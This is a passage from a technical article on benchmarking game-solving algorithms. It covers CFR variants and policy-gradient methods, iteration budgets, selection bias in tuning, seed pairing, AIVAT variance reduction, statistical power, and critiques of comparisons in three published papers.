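| Fictitious play | 0.19296 | 0.10165 | 0.28717 |

CFR+ resets negative regrets to zero. Discounted CFR gives less weight to early iterations. Predictive CFR uses the last iteration as a prediction of the next one, and PCFR+ combines this with the reset from CFR+.

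PCFR+ is the best of these in Abrupt Dark Hex, and discounted CFR is the best in the other two games. In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, PCFR+ also falls behind CFR+ and predictive CFR. There is no sampling error, so these differences are real, but they only show how the algorithms compare after 512 iterations. Ordinary Dark Hex doesn't separate the algorithms, since they all ended below 0.000001.

An iteration may take more computing time in one algorithm than in another. The slow part is going through the game to find the value of every move, which gives what Rudolph and colleagues call the gradient. They write that they "observe the gradients twice" in predictive CFR. If they compute it twice per iteration, and PCFR+ works the same way, then 256 iterations of PCFR+ take as much computing time as 512 of discounted CFR, and the fair comparison is between those two points. If PCFR+'s exploitability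 halves whenever its iterations double, it would have been about 0.00122 after 256 iterations in Abrupt Dark Hex, worse than discounted CFR's 0.00101 after 512.

But the phrase may only mean that the algorithm uses the same gradient twice. *Faster Game Solving via Hyperparameter Schedules* (Zhang, McAleer and Sandholm, 2024) describes PCFR+ as using the values it has just observed as its prediction for the next iteration. This needs no second calculation, so PCFR+ would keep its lead. Reporting the number of passes through the game would remove the doubt.

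The extra computation is clearer for Dynamic DCFR, in which a separately trained program adjusts the discounting while the solver runs. According to Zhang and colleagues, training that program took 24 hours on 200 processor cores, or 4,800 core hours, and running it adds work to every iteration. A graph with iterations on the horizontal axis doesn't account for the training or the added work.

### Solvers designed for a known number of iterations

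Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained program with a formula. Discounted CFR has a hyperparameter $\gamma$ that controls how fast the average strategy forgets early iterations. At iteration $t+1$, the algorithm multiplies the total so far by $(t/(t+1))^{\gamma}$ before adding the new strategy. The usual value is 2. Their preferred schedule is

$$\gamma = 30-\frac{5t}{n},$$

where $n$ is the total number of iterations planned. With $\gamma=2$, the last tenth of the iterations supplies about 27% of the average strategy, setting aside CFR's other weights. With the schedule it supplies about 94%.

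After 1,000 iterations on ten games, PCFR+ with the new schedule reached an exploitability that was on average 12.5 orders of magnitude lower than the previous best. That average overstates the typical gain, because a few games in which exploitability falls almost to zero can dominate it. In Leduc poker and the larger version of Liar's Dice, PCFR+ with the schedule was more than ten times worse than discounted CFR with its own schedules. In some other games, the new methods only equalled the old ones.

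Because the formula contains $n$, a user has to decide before starting when to stop. If a run planned for 10,000 iterations were stopped at 1,000, $\gamma$ would have stayed between 29.5 and 30. That is almost the same as fixing it at 30, which did worse than the schedule in both games where Zhang and colleagues tried it. The first 1,000 iterations of a long run therefore don't show how a run planned for 1,000 would perform. Their main result is supported at more than one stopping point, though. They examined starting values of $\gamma$ at 1,000 iterations, then repeated part of the comparison at 10,000, and the schedules still did better.

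Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, used AlphaEvolve to design algorithms. In AlphaEvolve, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, and the versions with the best scores become the starting points for further changes. They scored each version of CFR by its exploitability after exactly 1,000 iterations on four small games.

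The resulting algorithm, VAD-CFR, leaves the first 500 iterations out of its average strategy. In a comparison with seven earlier algorithms, including PCFR+ with the schedule above, it had the lowest exploitability in 15 of 18 games. But if the comparison had stopped at 400 iterations, VAD-CFR would have had no average strategy to test.

The prompts that Li and colleagues print do not mention the 1,000 iterations, so the language model most likely arrived at 500, half of that number, because programs with such a delay scored well. In runs of this length, VAD-CFR's exploitability without the delay was typically about 100 times higher on the 14 games held back for testing, and about 180,000 times higher on the four training games.

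The delay should matter much less in a longer run. Li and colleagues also built a simpler version, WOP-CFR, which keeps the delay and weights each later iteration by the square of its number. With this weighting but no delay, the first 500 iterations would supply 12.5% of the average after 1,000 iterations but only 0.0125% after 10,000. The new algorithms also worked in 14 test games they were not designed on, including some much larger ones. But every test ended at 1,000 iterations, so the results don't show how the algorithms would rank at 300 or 10,000.

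The same system produced a version of PSRO, which Li and colleagues scored after 100 iterations. It gradually changes some of its settings over the first 75 iterations. This time the fitted schedule was unnecessary, since freezing the settings slightly improved the results on the test games. A simplified version without the schedule did better still, and both versions beat the older methods on thousands of random games in runs of 20 to 100 iterations. So there is some evidence that the PSRO variants work at several run lengths, but no such evidence for the CFR variants.

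### Choosing and reporting a budget

1. Choose the main unit to suit the question. Use steps if real play is scarce and computing time if the game is a cheap simulation. For tabular solvers, count passes through the game.
2. Define a step. Say whether the total includes both players' moves, attempts at illegal moves and any games that the algorithm plays to compare its own strategies. Say which algorithms share a network between the seats.
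3. Report a second unit of cost for every algorithm, such as hours on named hardware. The number of network updates and the samples in each are also useful, because they don't depend on the machine. If the ranking differs between the two units, give both rankings.
4. List every setting that depends on the planned length, including learning rates that fall during the run, exploration that fades and iterations that the average leaves out. Check that each algorithm's main mechanism has time to operate before the run ends.
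5. Tune at the length of the final comparison. If that costs too much, train a few of the rejected configurations to full length as well, to see whether the short trials put them in the wrong order.
6. Publish the whole learning curve, as Rudolph and colleagues do for all their runs, and name the leader at several cut-offs fixed in advance, such as one, three, ten and thirty million steps. Where a setting depends on the planned length, start a separate run for each cut-off.
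7. Extend a few runs well past the main cut-off. In the 7,000-run study, training the best configuration of each algorithm in each game for 100 million steps, on three seeds, would take about 51,000 CPU hours, or 15% of what the study used. If two curves cross or are still getting closer at the end, report that instead of naming a single winner.

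## Using seeds: separate tuning from testing, pair the runs and state the uncertainty

Equal tuning and equal training budgets are not enough to make a comparison fair, because luck also affects every score. In the examples below, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of scores across runs of one configuration that differ only in the seed. Its value is an invented 0.04 unless stated otherwise.

### Why the best of many results looks too good

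Suppose a researcher tries 50 configurations of an algorithm, all with a true exploitability of 0.20, and averages three training runs with different seeds for each. Averaging three runs divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{3}$, from about 0.04 to about 0.023, so the averages scatter around 0.20. The configuration with the lowest average is the one with the luckiest seeds, and reporting that average makes the algorithm look better than it is, an error called *selection bias*.

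Its size follows from the same best-of-$n$ calculation as a tuning curve, with luck in place of real differences between configurations. If the averages follow a normal distribution, the lowest of $k$ averages lies $c_k$ standard deviations below the truth on average, where

$$c_k=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} k\,x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{k-1}\,dx$$

is the expected largest value among $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution, $\varphi$ is the density of that distribution and $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that one draw falls below $x$. With $m$ seeds per configuration, the bias is

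$$c_k\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

| Configurations tried | $c_k$ | Bias with 3 seeds each | Bias if $\sigma=0.04$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.67 $\sigma$ | 0.027 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.89 $\sigma$ | 0.036 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 1.30 $\sigma$ | 0.052 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 1.59 $\sigma$ | 0.063 |

An algorithm tuned with 50 configurations would appear to have an exploitability of 0.148, and an equally good one tuned with five would appear to have 0.173. The first algorithm's lead of 0.025 would come entirely from unequal tuning.

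Equal tuning doesn't always remove the problem. If one algorithm's runs vary three times as much as the other's, its bias is also three times as large. With 50 configurations each, the noisier algorithm would look 0.10 better than an equally good rival.

The bias is smaller in practice because real configurations differ in quality. If their true exploitabilities also vary, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the winner of a 50-configuration sweep is about 0.10 better than the average configuration, and its measured score overstates that advantage by 0.02.

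The same thing happens when researchers select runs instead of configurations. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, point out that some papers report only the best few of their runs. Keeping the best five of ten runs inflates an algorithm's mean score by 0.74 $\sigma$ on average. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) mentions published programs that search for the best seed. This search isn't useful, because a good seed can't be carried over to another game.

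### New seeds for the final test

The remedy is to train the chosen configuration again on seeds that were not used to choose it. For this reason, Rudolph and colleagues ran each of their five finalists with ten new seeds.

One graph in their appendix reintroduces a little of the bias. It plots ten runs of the best finalist for each algorithm and game, but they chose that finalist by its average over the same ten runs. If the five finalists were equally good, the bias would be $1.16\,\sigma/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.37 $\sigma$. With $\sigma=0.04$ that is 0.015, which is small compared with PPO's lead over ESCHER but possibly larger than any difference between PPO, PPG and MMD. Choosing the best finalist by its rank in the tuning round would have avoided this bias.

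In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024) recommend two rounds as a reasonable start, but note that the first round's runs are wasted and the final interval covers only part of the uncertainty. With 100 runs in the second round, researchers know very precisely how good the chosen configuration is, but not whether the sweep missed a better one because of unlucky seeds.

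Patterson and colleagues propose an alternative that uses less compute because it has only one round. Researchers train every configuration about ten times. For each configuration, they then draw ten of its runs at random, with repeats allowed, and average them. They record the best average across configurations and repeat the drawing many times. This shows how much the tuned result depends on luck, which the usual two rounds do not. But as they describe it, the procedure doesn't remove selection bias, because each repetition records the same average that was used to pick the winner. Redrawing the runs adds noise, which increases the bias. For 50 equally good configurations, the bias would be about 0.98 $\sigma$, compared with 0.71 $\sigma$ for reporting the best average from the original runs.

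Researchers can fix this by choosing the winner from the runs in each random draw and scoring it on the runs left out, which are about a third of a configuration's runs. With only three seeds, they can choose on two and score on the third, then repeat until each seed has been used for scoring. Applied to Rudolph and colleagues' tuning runs, this method could produce tuning curves without selection bias or extra training, although each choice would rest on two seeds instead of three.

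Fixing the seed numbers in advance helps. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) used seeds 100 to 109 for tuning and 1 to 10 for most of the evaluation, and kept pilot runs out of the final results. Readers with the logs can check that the two sets don't overlap.

### When pairing the runs helps

New seeds remove the bias but not the noise. One way to reduce the noise without more training is to pair the runs, so that both algorithms face the same luck. Researchers then subtract one score from the other within each pair and average the differences. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two scores in a pair, and $n$ is the number of pairs, the variance of the average difference is

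$$\frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}{n},$$

which is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)/n$ when both algorithms are equally noisy. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured difference and the true one. With ten pairs:

| Correlation | Standard error | Unpaired runs per algorithm for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.020 | 8 |
| 0 | 0.018 | 10 |
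| 0.5 | 0.013 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 0.006 | 100 |

If the paired scores are uncorrelated, pairing makes the 95% interval about 8% wider, because the test estimates the noise from ten differences instead of twenty scores. A negative correlation widens the interval further.

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, found very high correlations in an economic simulator with 100 households and a government that learns its own tax policy. Sharma trained the government on 22 seeds, each with and without the option of paying everyone a basic income. Across three training goals and two outcomes, the correlations between paired runs ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. Under one goal, the basic income lowered wealth inequality by 0.039 on the Gini scale. The 95% interval for the reduction was 0.027 to 0.052 with pairing, but without pairing it ran from a reduction of 0.097 to an increase of 0.018.

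These correlations are probably much higher than those between PPO and NFSP would be. Sharma's two versions had the same learning algorithm, hyperparameters and training length. The seed seems to have determined which of a few broad tax policies the government settled on, and the basic income then changed the details. We have no such reason to expect two different learning algorithms to reach similar policies from the same seed.

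Two programs given the same seed often still face different random events. Patterson and colleagues give the example of two learners whose networks differ in size. Each program uses one random number generator for everything. The larger network needs more random numbers for its initial values, so the two generators are at different points when the task begins, and the learners start in different places. Using separate generators for the network and the task would solve this problem.

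Giving two runs the same dice rolls or cards would not keep them aligned for long. Suppose PPO and NFSP train on Liar's Dice with the same list of dice rolls. As soon as one makes a bid that the other would not, the rest of that game differs, and so does what each learns from it. Their games also end after different numbers of bids, so after 1,000 steps they will be at different places in the list. Each roll is a tiny part of a ten-million-step run, so sharing the rolls is unlikely to remove much of the noise. The four board games in the 7,000-run study have no dice or cards to share.

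Pairing is more promising when the two things under comparison stay alike, or when training is over:

- Two variants of one algorithm can start from the same networks. MMD and PPO are a good candidate, since Rudolph and colleagues' MMD is their PPO with one extra term.
- Two algorithms can train on the same randomly generated games, if some of those games are much harder than others.
- Two frozen strategies can play the same opponents, including opponents that somebody trained earlier for the purpose.
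- Two frozen poker programs can play the same deals.

Nobody seems to have published the correlation between paired runs for the algorithms in the 7,000-run study. Researchers can measure it in their own data, but ten pairs give only a rough figure. If the true correlation is zero, the measured one will still be above 0.3 or below −0.3 about 40% of the time. Researchers should therefore choose between a paired and an unpaired test before training, because trying both and reporting the more favourable result would again introduce selection bias.

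### Duplicate deals and AIVAT

In a single hand of poker, the deal often affects the result more than the players' skill does. With *duplicate deals*, two programs play each deal twice, swapping seats and cards the second time. Suppose program A wins 10 chips with the stronger cards. In the replay, program B holds those cards and wins 7. A finishes 3 chips ahead, and that lead isn't due to better cards, since each program held the stronger ones once.

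The more negative the correlation between A's results in the two hands, the fewer hands are needed. With a correlation of −0.6, the same precision takes 40% as many hands as independent deals would. Some luck remains, because both programs randomize their moves and a different bet can end the hand early. The method also requires players who don't remember the first hand. This is possible for programs but not for human professionals, so matches against people need two teams or another method.

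*AIVAT* (2016) introduced such a method, which corrects each result for the luck that can be calculated. It requires a rough estimate of how much each situation is worth to a player. Each time a card is dealt, the method takes the estimated value of the situation with that card, subtracts the average value over all the cards that could have come, and removes the difference from the final result.

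Say a player is equally likely to get a high or a low card, and the estimated values of these cards are +2 and −2. The player wins 5 chips with the high card and loses 1 with the low card. Subtracting the estimated values gives corrected results of 3 and 1. The average is still 2, but the gap between the two hands has shrunk from 6 chips to 2. With poor estimates of +0.5 and −0.5, the corrected results would be 4.5 and −0.5. The gap would shrink only to 5, but the average would still be 2. The method is therefore unbiased however good or bad the estimate is, provided that nobody adjusts the estimate after seeing the hands it will correct.

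AIVAT applies the same correction to the random moves of any player whose strategy is known. It also uses each real hand as evidence about many others that player could have held. Opponents can't see the player's cards, so they would have made the same bets if the player had held a different hand and bet in the same way.

*AIVAT* reports a standard deviation about three times lower in a real game, which means about ten times fewer hands are needed for the same precision. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports a similar 68% reduction compared with earlier techniques, in a test on a million hands of no-limit Texas hold'em. Needing fewer hands helps most in matches against people, which can take a long time. The match between the poker program Libratus and four professionals lasted 20 days, according to *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*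 (2026). The same paper describes the evaluations of two other poker programs, DeepStack and Pluribus, as among the best-known uses of AIVAT.

Neither method reduces the luck in training. Playing a million hands between one PPO network and one NFSP network measures those two networks very precisely, but it doesn't show how networks trained from other seeds would have performed. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of language models, likewise notes that 200 test questions do not count as 200 training seeds. Rudolph and colleagues computed their match results exactly, so all the luck in their study came from training.

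### Identical runs that looked different

Henderson and colleagues gave the best-known warning about relying on a small number of runs. They trained TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, ten times with the same configuration to make a simulated two-legged cheetah run. They split the ten runs into two groups of five and plotted the average of each group. The two curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a statistical test gave a *p-value* of 0.0016. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the two algorithms were equally good, and researchers usually treat anything below 0.05 as significant.

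The example shows that this can happen, but not how often. There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two equal groups, and the most lopsided split will nearly always look impressive. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, which reported the effect a month earlier, tested whether such a split was possible. Henderson and colleagues also averaged their test over all of training, where neighbouring points are far from independent, so the 0.0016 is hard to interpret.

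Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, measured how often a test finds a difference between identical algorithms. They first compared two sets of DDPG runs on the cheetah task, with five seeds each, as if the sets came from different algorithms, and got a p-value of 0.031. They then repeatedly drew two random groups from 42 runs of one DDPG configuration and tested each pair for a difference. A correct test would find one 5% of the time.

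They tried two tests. Welch's t-test compares the difference between the averages with the spread of the runs and allows the two algorithms to have different spreads. The bootstrap redraws the runs at random, with repeats, and measures how much the difference changes. With five runs per group, the bootstrap found a false difference about 10% of the time and Welch's test slightly more than 5%. At those rates, false differences like Henderson's should still turn up too often in a literature with thousands of comparisons.

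### How many runs a comparison needs

False alarms are only half of the problem, because a small study can also miss a real difference. The chance of detecting a difference of a given size is the test's *power*, and researchers usually aim for 80%. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of runs for each algorithm is roughly

$$n\approx\frac{2\sigma^2(1.96+0.84)^2}{\Delta^2}\approx\frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2},$$

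where $\Delta$ is the true difference. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The table adds the few extra runs that small samples need.

| True difference in exploitability | Unpaired runs per algorithm | Pairs, if the correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.04 | 17 | 10 |
| 0.02 | 64 | 34 |
| 0.01 | about 250 | about 130 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. With ten unpaired runs per algorithm, a study has 80% power only for differences of about 0.053 or more. Published advice is consistent with these calculations. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), a follow-up to *How Many Random Seeds?*, recommends about 20 runs to detect a difference of one standard deviation. *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies the formula to reinforcement learning for language models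 and finds that detecting a gain of five percentage points takes 16 seeds, while detecting a gain of two takes about a hundred.

Colas and colleagues show how a study with too few runs can miss a difference. They compared two versions of DDPG that explore in different ways. With five runs each, the averages were 3,523 and 4,905, but the p-value was 0.1, above the usual 0.05 threshold. They calculated a 51% chance of missing a difference of that size, which would fall to 19% with ten runs each. When they trained ten of each, the p-value fell to 0.0037. Their calculation assumes a one-sided test, which looks for a lead in only one direction. A two-sided test would need about 13 runs each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

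*Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) compares a training method with four baselines. Its five-seed test found no significant difference in one environment. A simulation based on the noise in those runs showed that the test would have detected even a 1.5-fold difference only 33% of the time, rising to 69% with ten seeds and 84% with fifteen. The fifteen-seed test then found a difference from every baseline, with p-values below 0.002. When each test uses the 5% level, adding seeds and testing again after a disappointing result can raise the overall false-alarm rate to nearly 10%, but these p-values are low enough that this hardly matters here.

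The formula requires a value for $\sigma$, and a small pilot study gives an imprecise estimate. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests a pilot of about ten seeds. With ten runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be 0.7 to 1.8 times the measured one, so the number of runs required could be from half to more than three times the calculated number. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 pilot runs and then more seeds than the formula gives. Runs from a tuning sweep can replace a separate pilot. Ten good configurations with three seeds each give about as much information about $\sigma$ as 21 runs of one configuration, if all ten are similarly noisy.

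Very small samples can also look precise by accident. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for learning under safety constraints, includes eight tasks with 20 seeds each. Three seeds were not enough to rank the methods. On two tasks, the 95% interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to give similar results and the next 17 did not. *CRAX* concludes that seeds beyond the fifth add little on most tasks, since its intervals had already narrowed from about 40% with three seeds to 22% with five. Five seeds are reasonable for a rough estimate of one method's performance, but an interval of 22% can't separate two methods that differ by 10%.

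### Averages, intervals and rare failures

Researchers often check whether the intervals around two algorithms' averages overlap. Patterson and colleagues point out that this is a weak test. With $\sigma=0.04$ and ten runs each, two 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the averages are 0.057 apart, although a difference of 0.038 is significant. An interval around the difference itself avoids this problem and shows how large the difference might be.

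Readers also need to know what a shaded band means. In their graph of the best finalists, Rudolph and colleagues shade one standard deviation on either side of the average. This band shows how much individual runs vary, so it doesn't shrink as the number of runs grows. A 95% interval for the average of ten runs would extend about 0.7 standard deviations on either side.

Rare failures are harder to deal with. When Patterson and colleagues trained DQN on Puddle World, a simple navigation task, about 5% of runs went badly wrong. Ten runs have a 60% chance of including none of these failures, which makes both the average and the interval look too good. About 20 runs gave accurate bootstrap intervals, and 30 gave an accurate average. *Probe with Participation Trophies* calculates that if something never happens in eight runs, its true rate could still be as high as 37%. For the ten evaluation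 seeds in the 7,000-run study, the figure is 31%.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), by Agarwal and colleagues, popularised another average, the *interquartile mean*, which pools the runs from all tasks, drops the best and worst quarters and averages the rest. The paper calculates the confidence interval with a stratified bootstrap, which redraws runs separately within each task, recalculates the interquartile mean and repeats this many times. The interquartile mean suits large collections of tasks such as the Atari games, where a few extreme scores would otherwise dominate the average. It needs fewer runs than the median for the same precision, though Agarwal and colleagues warn that the intervals are too narrow with three runs per task.

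The interquartile mean can be seriously misleading for the games in the 7,000-run study. In 3x3 Dark Hex, PSRO solved the game on some seeds and failed on others. If eight of ten runs end with an exploitability of 0 and two end with 1, the interquartile mean is 0, the same as for a perfect algorithm, while the ordinary average is 0.2. If the five games are pooled with ten runs each, the interquartile mean drops the worst 12 or 13 runs, which can include every run from an algorithm's hardest game. Exploitability can't go above 1 in these games, so extreme values have a limited effect on an ordinary average, and there is little reason to drop them.

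### Many tests, and results that look equal

Comparing every pair of seven algorithms in five games takes 105 tests, 21 per game. If all seven were equally good, about five tests would still be significant at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a p-value would have to be below about 0.0005 to count as significant. Holm's method gives the same protection but is less strict, because it relaxes the threshold step by step after the smallest p-value passes. Patterson and colleagues prefer to ask fewer questions. Testing the policy gradient hypothesis might only require comparing PPO with NFSP, PSRO and ESCHER in each game, which is 15 tests.

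To show that two algorithms are equal, researchers have to choose a margin they consider unimportant and demonstrate that the true difference lies inside it. A non-significant difference isn't enough. Yu applied this test when comparing a method that learns only from judgements of which attempt was better with GRPO, which sees the actual scores. None of the differences on the four tasks was significant, but with ten seeds and a margin of 10% of GRPO's improvement over random play, Yu could establish equality on only one task. On the other three, the runs varied too much to tell whether the methods were equal.

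The same caution applies to the claim that PPO, PPG and MMD perform equally well. With $\sigma=0.04$, showing that two of them are equal to within a margin of 0.02 would take about 70 runs each. Ten runs each would not be enough, even if the two averages were identical.

### A three-seed finding that ten seeds overturned

Yu's paper also reports a finding that did not hold with more seeds. An early sweep with three seeds suggested that the comparison-based method was the least sensitive to its hyperparameters. Yu then wrote down a test, a decision rule and a prediction before running a larger sweep. This sweep covered nine combinations of learning rate and update epochs, with ten seeds for each. Yu measured sensitivity by how much of an algorithm's best improvement over random play remained with its worst settings.

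| Task | Comparison-based method | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | 89% | 86% | 54% |
| Acrobot (swinging up a pendulum) | 74% | 83% | 92% |

Yu had predicted that the comparison-based method would beat PPO on both LunarLander and Acrobot. It did on LunarLander, but PPO was clearly better on Acrobot, and Yu withdrew the general claim. Without the written prediction, Yu could easily have reported LunarLander as a confirmation and treated Acrobot as an exception.

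Selection bias affects this measure too, because it compares the best of nine noisy averages with the worst. If all nine settings were equally good, luck alone would separate the best from the worst by about 1.7 $\sigma$ with three seeds and 0.9 $\sigma$ with ten. A noisier algorithm therefore looks more sensitive. This may explain part of the result on Acrobot, where one of ten standard runs of the comparison-based method failed badly.

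### Which advice still holds

| Advice | Verdict for game-solving algorithms |
|---|---|
| Use five seeds, as many papers did in 2017 | Only enough for gaps of more than about two standard deviations |
| Test the winner of a sweep on new seeds | Still essential, however many seeds the sweep used |
| Prefer Welch's t-test to the bootstrap (Colas and colleagues) | Right for one game with 10 to 20 runs per algorithm |
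| Use the bootstrap by default (Patterson and colleagues) | Reasonable from about 20 runs per algorithm |
| Report the interquartile mean (Agarwal and colleagues) | Useful for dozens of games, but not for one or five |
| Pair the seeds (Patterson and colleagues, Sharma) | Worth doing for close variants and for test matches; of doubtful value for unrelated learners |

The two recommendations about the bootstrap conflict less than they seem to. Patterson and colleagues accept that the bootstrap needs more data and suggest a t-test when the runs look roughly normal. Neither method is reliable when a few runs fail completely, so a paper should plot every run as a point. With 50 evaluation runs per algorithm and game, this takes no more space than a box plot. Those 50 runs come from only five configurations, so they are not fully independent. An interval for the algorithm as a whole should therefore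 treat each configuration's average as one observation. An interval for a single configuration can use its ten runs.

A complete result for one game can fit in a sentence, such as "PPO's exploitability was 0.05 lower than NFSP's (95% interval 0.01 to 0.09, Welch's test), with one configuration of each, fixed after tuning, and ten new seeds."

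## Checking a published comparison: three papers examined

Readers can check much of a published comparison without training anything, by asking what the paper claims, who tuned each algorithm, over which range, for how long, on which seeds and with which measure. The three papers here each introduce an algorithm and report that it beats older ones. All three give enough detail for a reader to test that claim, which many papers don't.

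### What each paper claims

Yu, Liu and colleagues (not the team that tested PPO in StarCraft) introduced NashPG in *Nash Policy Gradient* (2025). NashPG is PPO with a penalty for moving away from a reference strategy. After a set number of updates, the current strategy becomes the new reference. The first version of the paper, from October 2025, claimed exploitability comparable to or lower than that of earlier algorithms on standard benchmark games, and consistently higher Elo ratings in Battleship and no-limit poker. The revised paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* as *NashPG* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). This version, used below, reports average winnings in matches and marks two of the results as too close to call.

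Fan and Farina claim that VRPO, their variant of PPO, has over 15% lower exploitability than four other tuned algorithms in three of the games from the 7,000-run study. The four are ordinary PPO, MMD, PPG and MAPPO, a version of PPO whose prediction network receives both players' hidden information during training.

VRPO changes how PPO evaluates a move. PPO normally uses generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which depends on what happened later in the game. In matching pennies, neither choice is better than the other at equilibrium, so the correct estimate for the first player's choice is zero. But GAE can return +1 or −1, depending on which side the second player picked, even if the network's predictions are perfect. VRPO averages over the second player's possible choices and gets zero.

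In the oldest of the three papers, *Model-Free Online Learning in Unknown Sequential Decision Making Problems and Games* (2021), Farina and Sandholm designed a form of CFR for a player who doesn't know the game's structure in advance. They proved that its average regret very probably shrinks towards zero, even against a hostile opponent. They also reported that it had the lowest exploitability of any algorithm they tested in Kuhn and Leduc poker, often by a factor of two to four. Only the exploitability claim depends on a fair comparison, because the proof holds regardless of how well the other algorithms were tuned.

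### Who tuned the rivals, and over which range

Farina and Sandholm tuned two competing policy gradient methods far more than their own algorithm. Both methods came from an earlier paper, and two of its authors, Marc Lanctot and Vinicius Zambaldi, helped tune them for Leduc. The search covered 162 combinations of five hyperparameters for each method, with five runs per combination, or 1,620 runs across both methods. Farina and Sandholm tried only 16 versions of their own algorithm. They reported the best of the 162 combinations for each competing method, so selection bias probably made those methods look slightly too good.

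The paper also lists the five best configurations of each method, so readers can check whether the search range was wide enough. All ten use an entropy setting of 0.01, the lower of the two values searched. Both winning configurations use a learning rate of 0.05 for the strategy, the highest value searched. Better settings may therefore lie outside the range, even though the search covered many combinations.

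The other two rivals got much less tuning. NFSP ran with OpenSpiel's recommended settings. Online MCCFR, an earlier form of CFR that learns from sampled games, was tested with three values of its one hyperparameter. The evidence that the new algorithm beats NFSP is therefore weaker than the evidence that it beats the policy gradient methods.

The two newer papers divided their tuning effort differently:

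| | NashPG | VRPO | Farina and Sandholm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals | NFSP, PSRO, R-NaD, MMD | PPO, MAPPO, MMD, PPG | NFSP, online MCCFR, two policy gradient methods |
| Games with exact exploitability | Kuhn, Leduc, 3x3 Abrupt Dark Hex, Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 3x3 Abrupt Dark Hex, Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, Liar's Dice | Kuhn, Leduc |
| Search for the new algorithm | Regularisation strength, on Kuhn and Leduc | 16 configurations per game | 16 versions per game |
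| Search for the rivals | The same search for MMD and R-NaD | 10 of VRPO's 16 configurations per game | From none for NFSP to 162 combinations |
| Seeds in the main comparison | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The ten configurations that VRPO shared with its rivals come from three sweeps in the appendix that each vary only one hyperparameter. The other six come from two more sweeps that Fan and Farina ran for VRPO alone, varying how many past games its prediction network learns from and how many training passes that network gets per iteration. The main comparison uses matched learning rates, and CleanRL's defaults for settings that only one algorithm has.

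### Why sharing a value is not the same as tuning equally

Yu and colleagues gave every algorithm the same learning rate, entropy coefficient and rollout length. They also tried several regularisation strengths for NashPG, R-NaD and MMD on Kuhn and Leduc poker. Very low and very high values did badly, and 0.2 worked well for all three algorithms in both games, so they used 0.2 everywhere else.

Choosing the value on two tiny games and then testing it on five others meant that lucky runs in those five could not have influenced the choice. This approach also suits a user who wants one setting for every game. But it doesn't show how the algorithms compare when each has a good setting, because regularisation strength serves a different purpose in MMD.

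Yu and colleagues point out that a high regularization strength mostly slows learning in NashPG and R-NaD, where the reference strategy keeps changing. In their version of MMD, the reference always plays every move equally often, so a high strength leaves the final strategy further from the equilibrium.

A small invented game shows the size of the effect. Two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 point if both choose heads, wins 0.25 if both choose tails and loses 0.5 if they differ. At equilibrium, each player chooses heads a third of the time. If the players learn perfectly, their strategies settle at these exploitabilities:

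| Method | Strength | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference, as in MMD | 0.2 | 0.041 |
| Fixed reference, as in MMD | 0.05 | 0.011 |
| Changing reference, after two rounds | 0.2 | 0.012 |
| Changing reference, after three rounds | 0.2 | 0.009 |

If both methods used 0.2, the changing reference would look more than three times as good as the fixed one after two rounds. If the fixed reference used 0.05 instead, the two would be about equal at that point. The changing reference would still do better eventually, because it keeps approaching the equilibrium.

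Something similar probably happened to MMD in the NashPG comparison. In Fan and Farina's sweep, MMD had an exploitability of 0.219 in Abrupt Dark Hex when the strength started at 0.2, but 0.115 when it started at 0.05. In Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, the figures were 0.173 and 0.113. This is only indirect evidence, because their networks and run lengths were different and the strength fell by half during each run. But Yu and colleagues compared NashPG with MMD in these two games, among others, so a separate MMD sweep there would show how much of NashPG's lead remains.

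It is also unclear what regularization strength MMD used. The main text gives 0.2 for all later experiments. The appendix gives MMD a magnet coefficient of 0.05 and lists an entropy coefficient of 0.1 among the shared PPO settings. For MMD, both terms pull the strategy towards random play. If the entropy bonus was also active in NashPG, then NashPG's final strategy was biased too, because changing the reference doesn't remove an entropy bonus. A reader would have to check the published code to find out which settings were used.

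Yu and colleagues tried lowering MMD's strength during training, as its inventors had suggested. On Kuhn poker, they reduced it steadily from 0.2 or 0.4 to 0.001, and exploitability fell at first and then rose. This is a good reason not to go as low as 0.001, but the schedule in the original MMD experiments stopped at 0.05, fifty times higher.

### VRPO's lead at different settings

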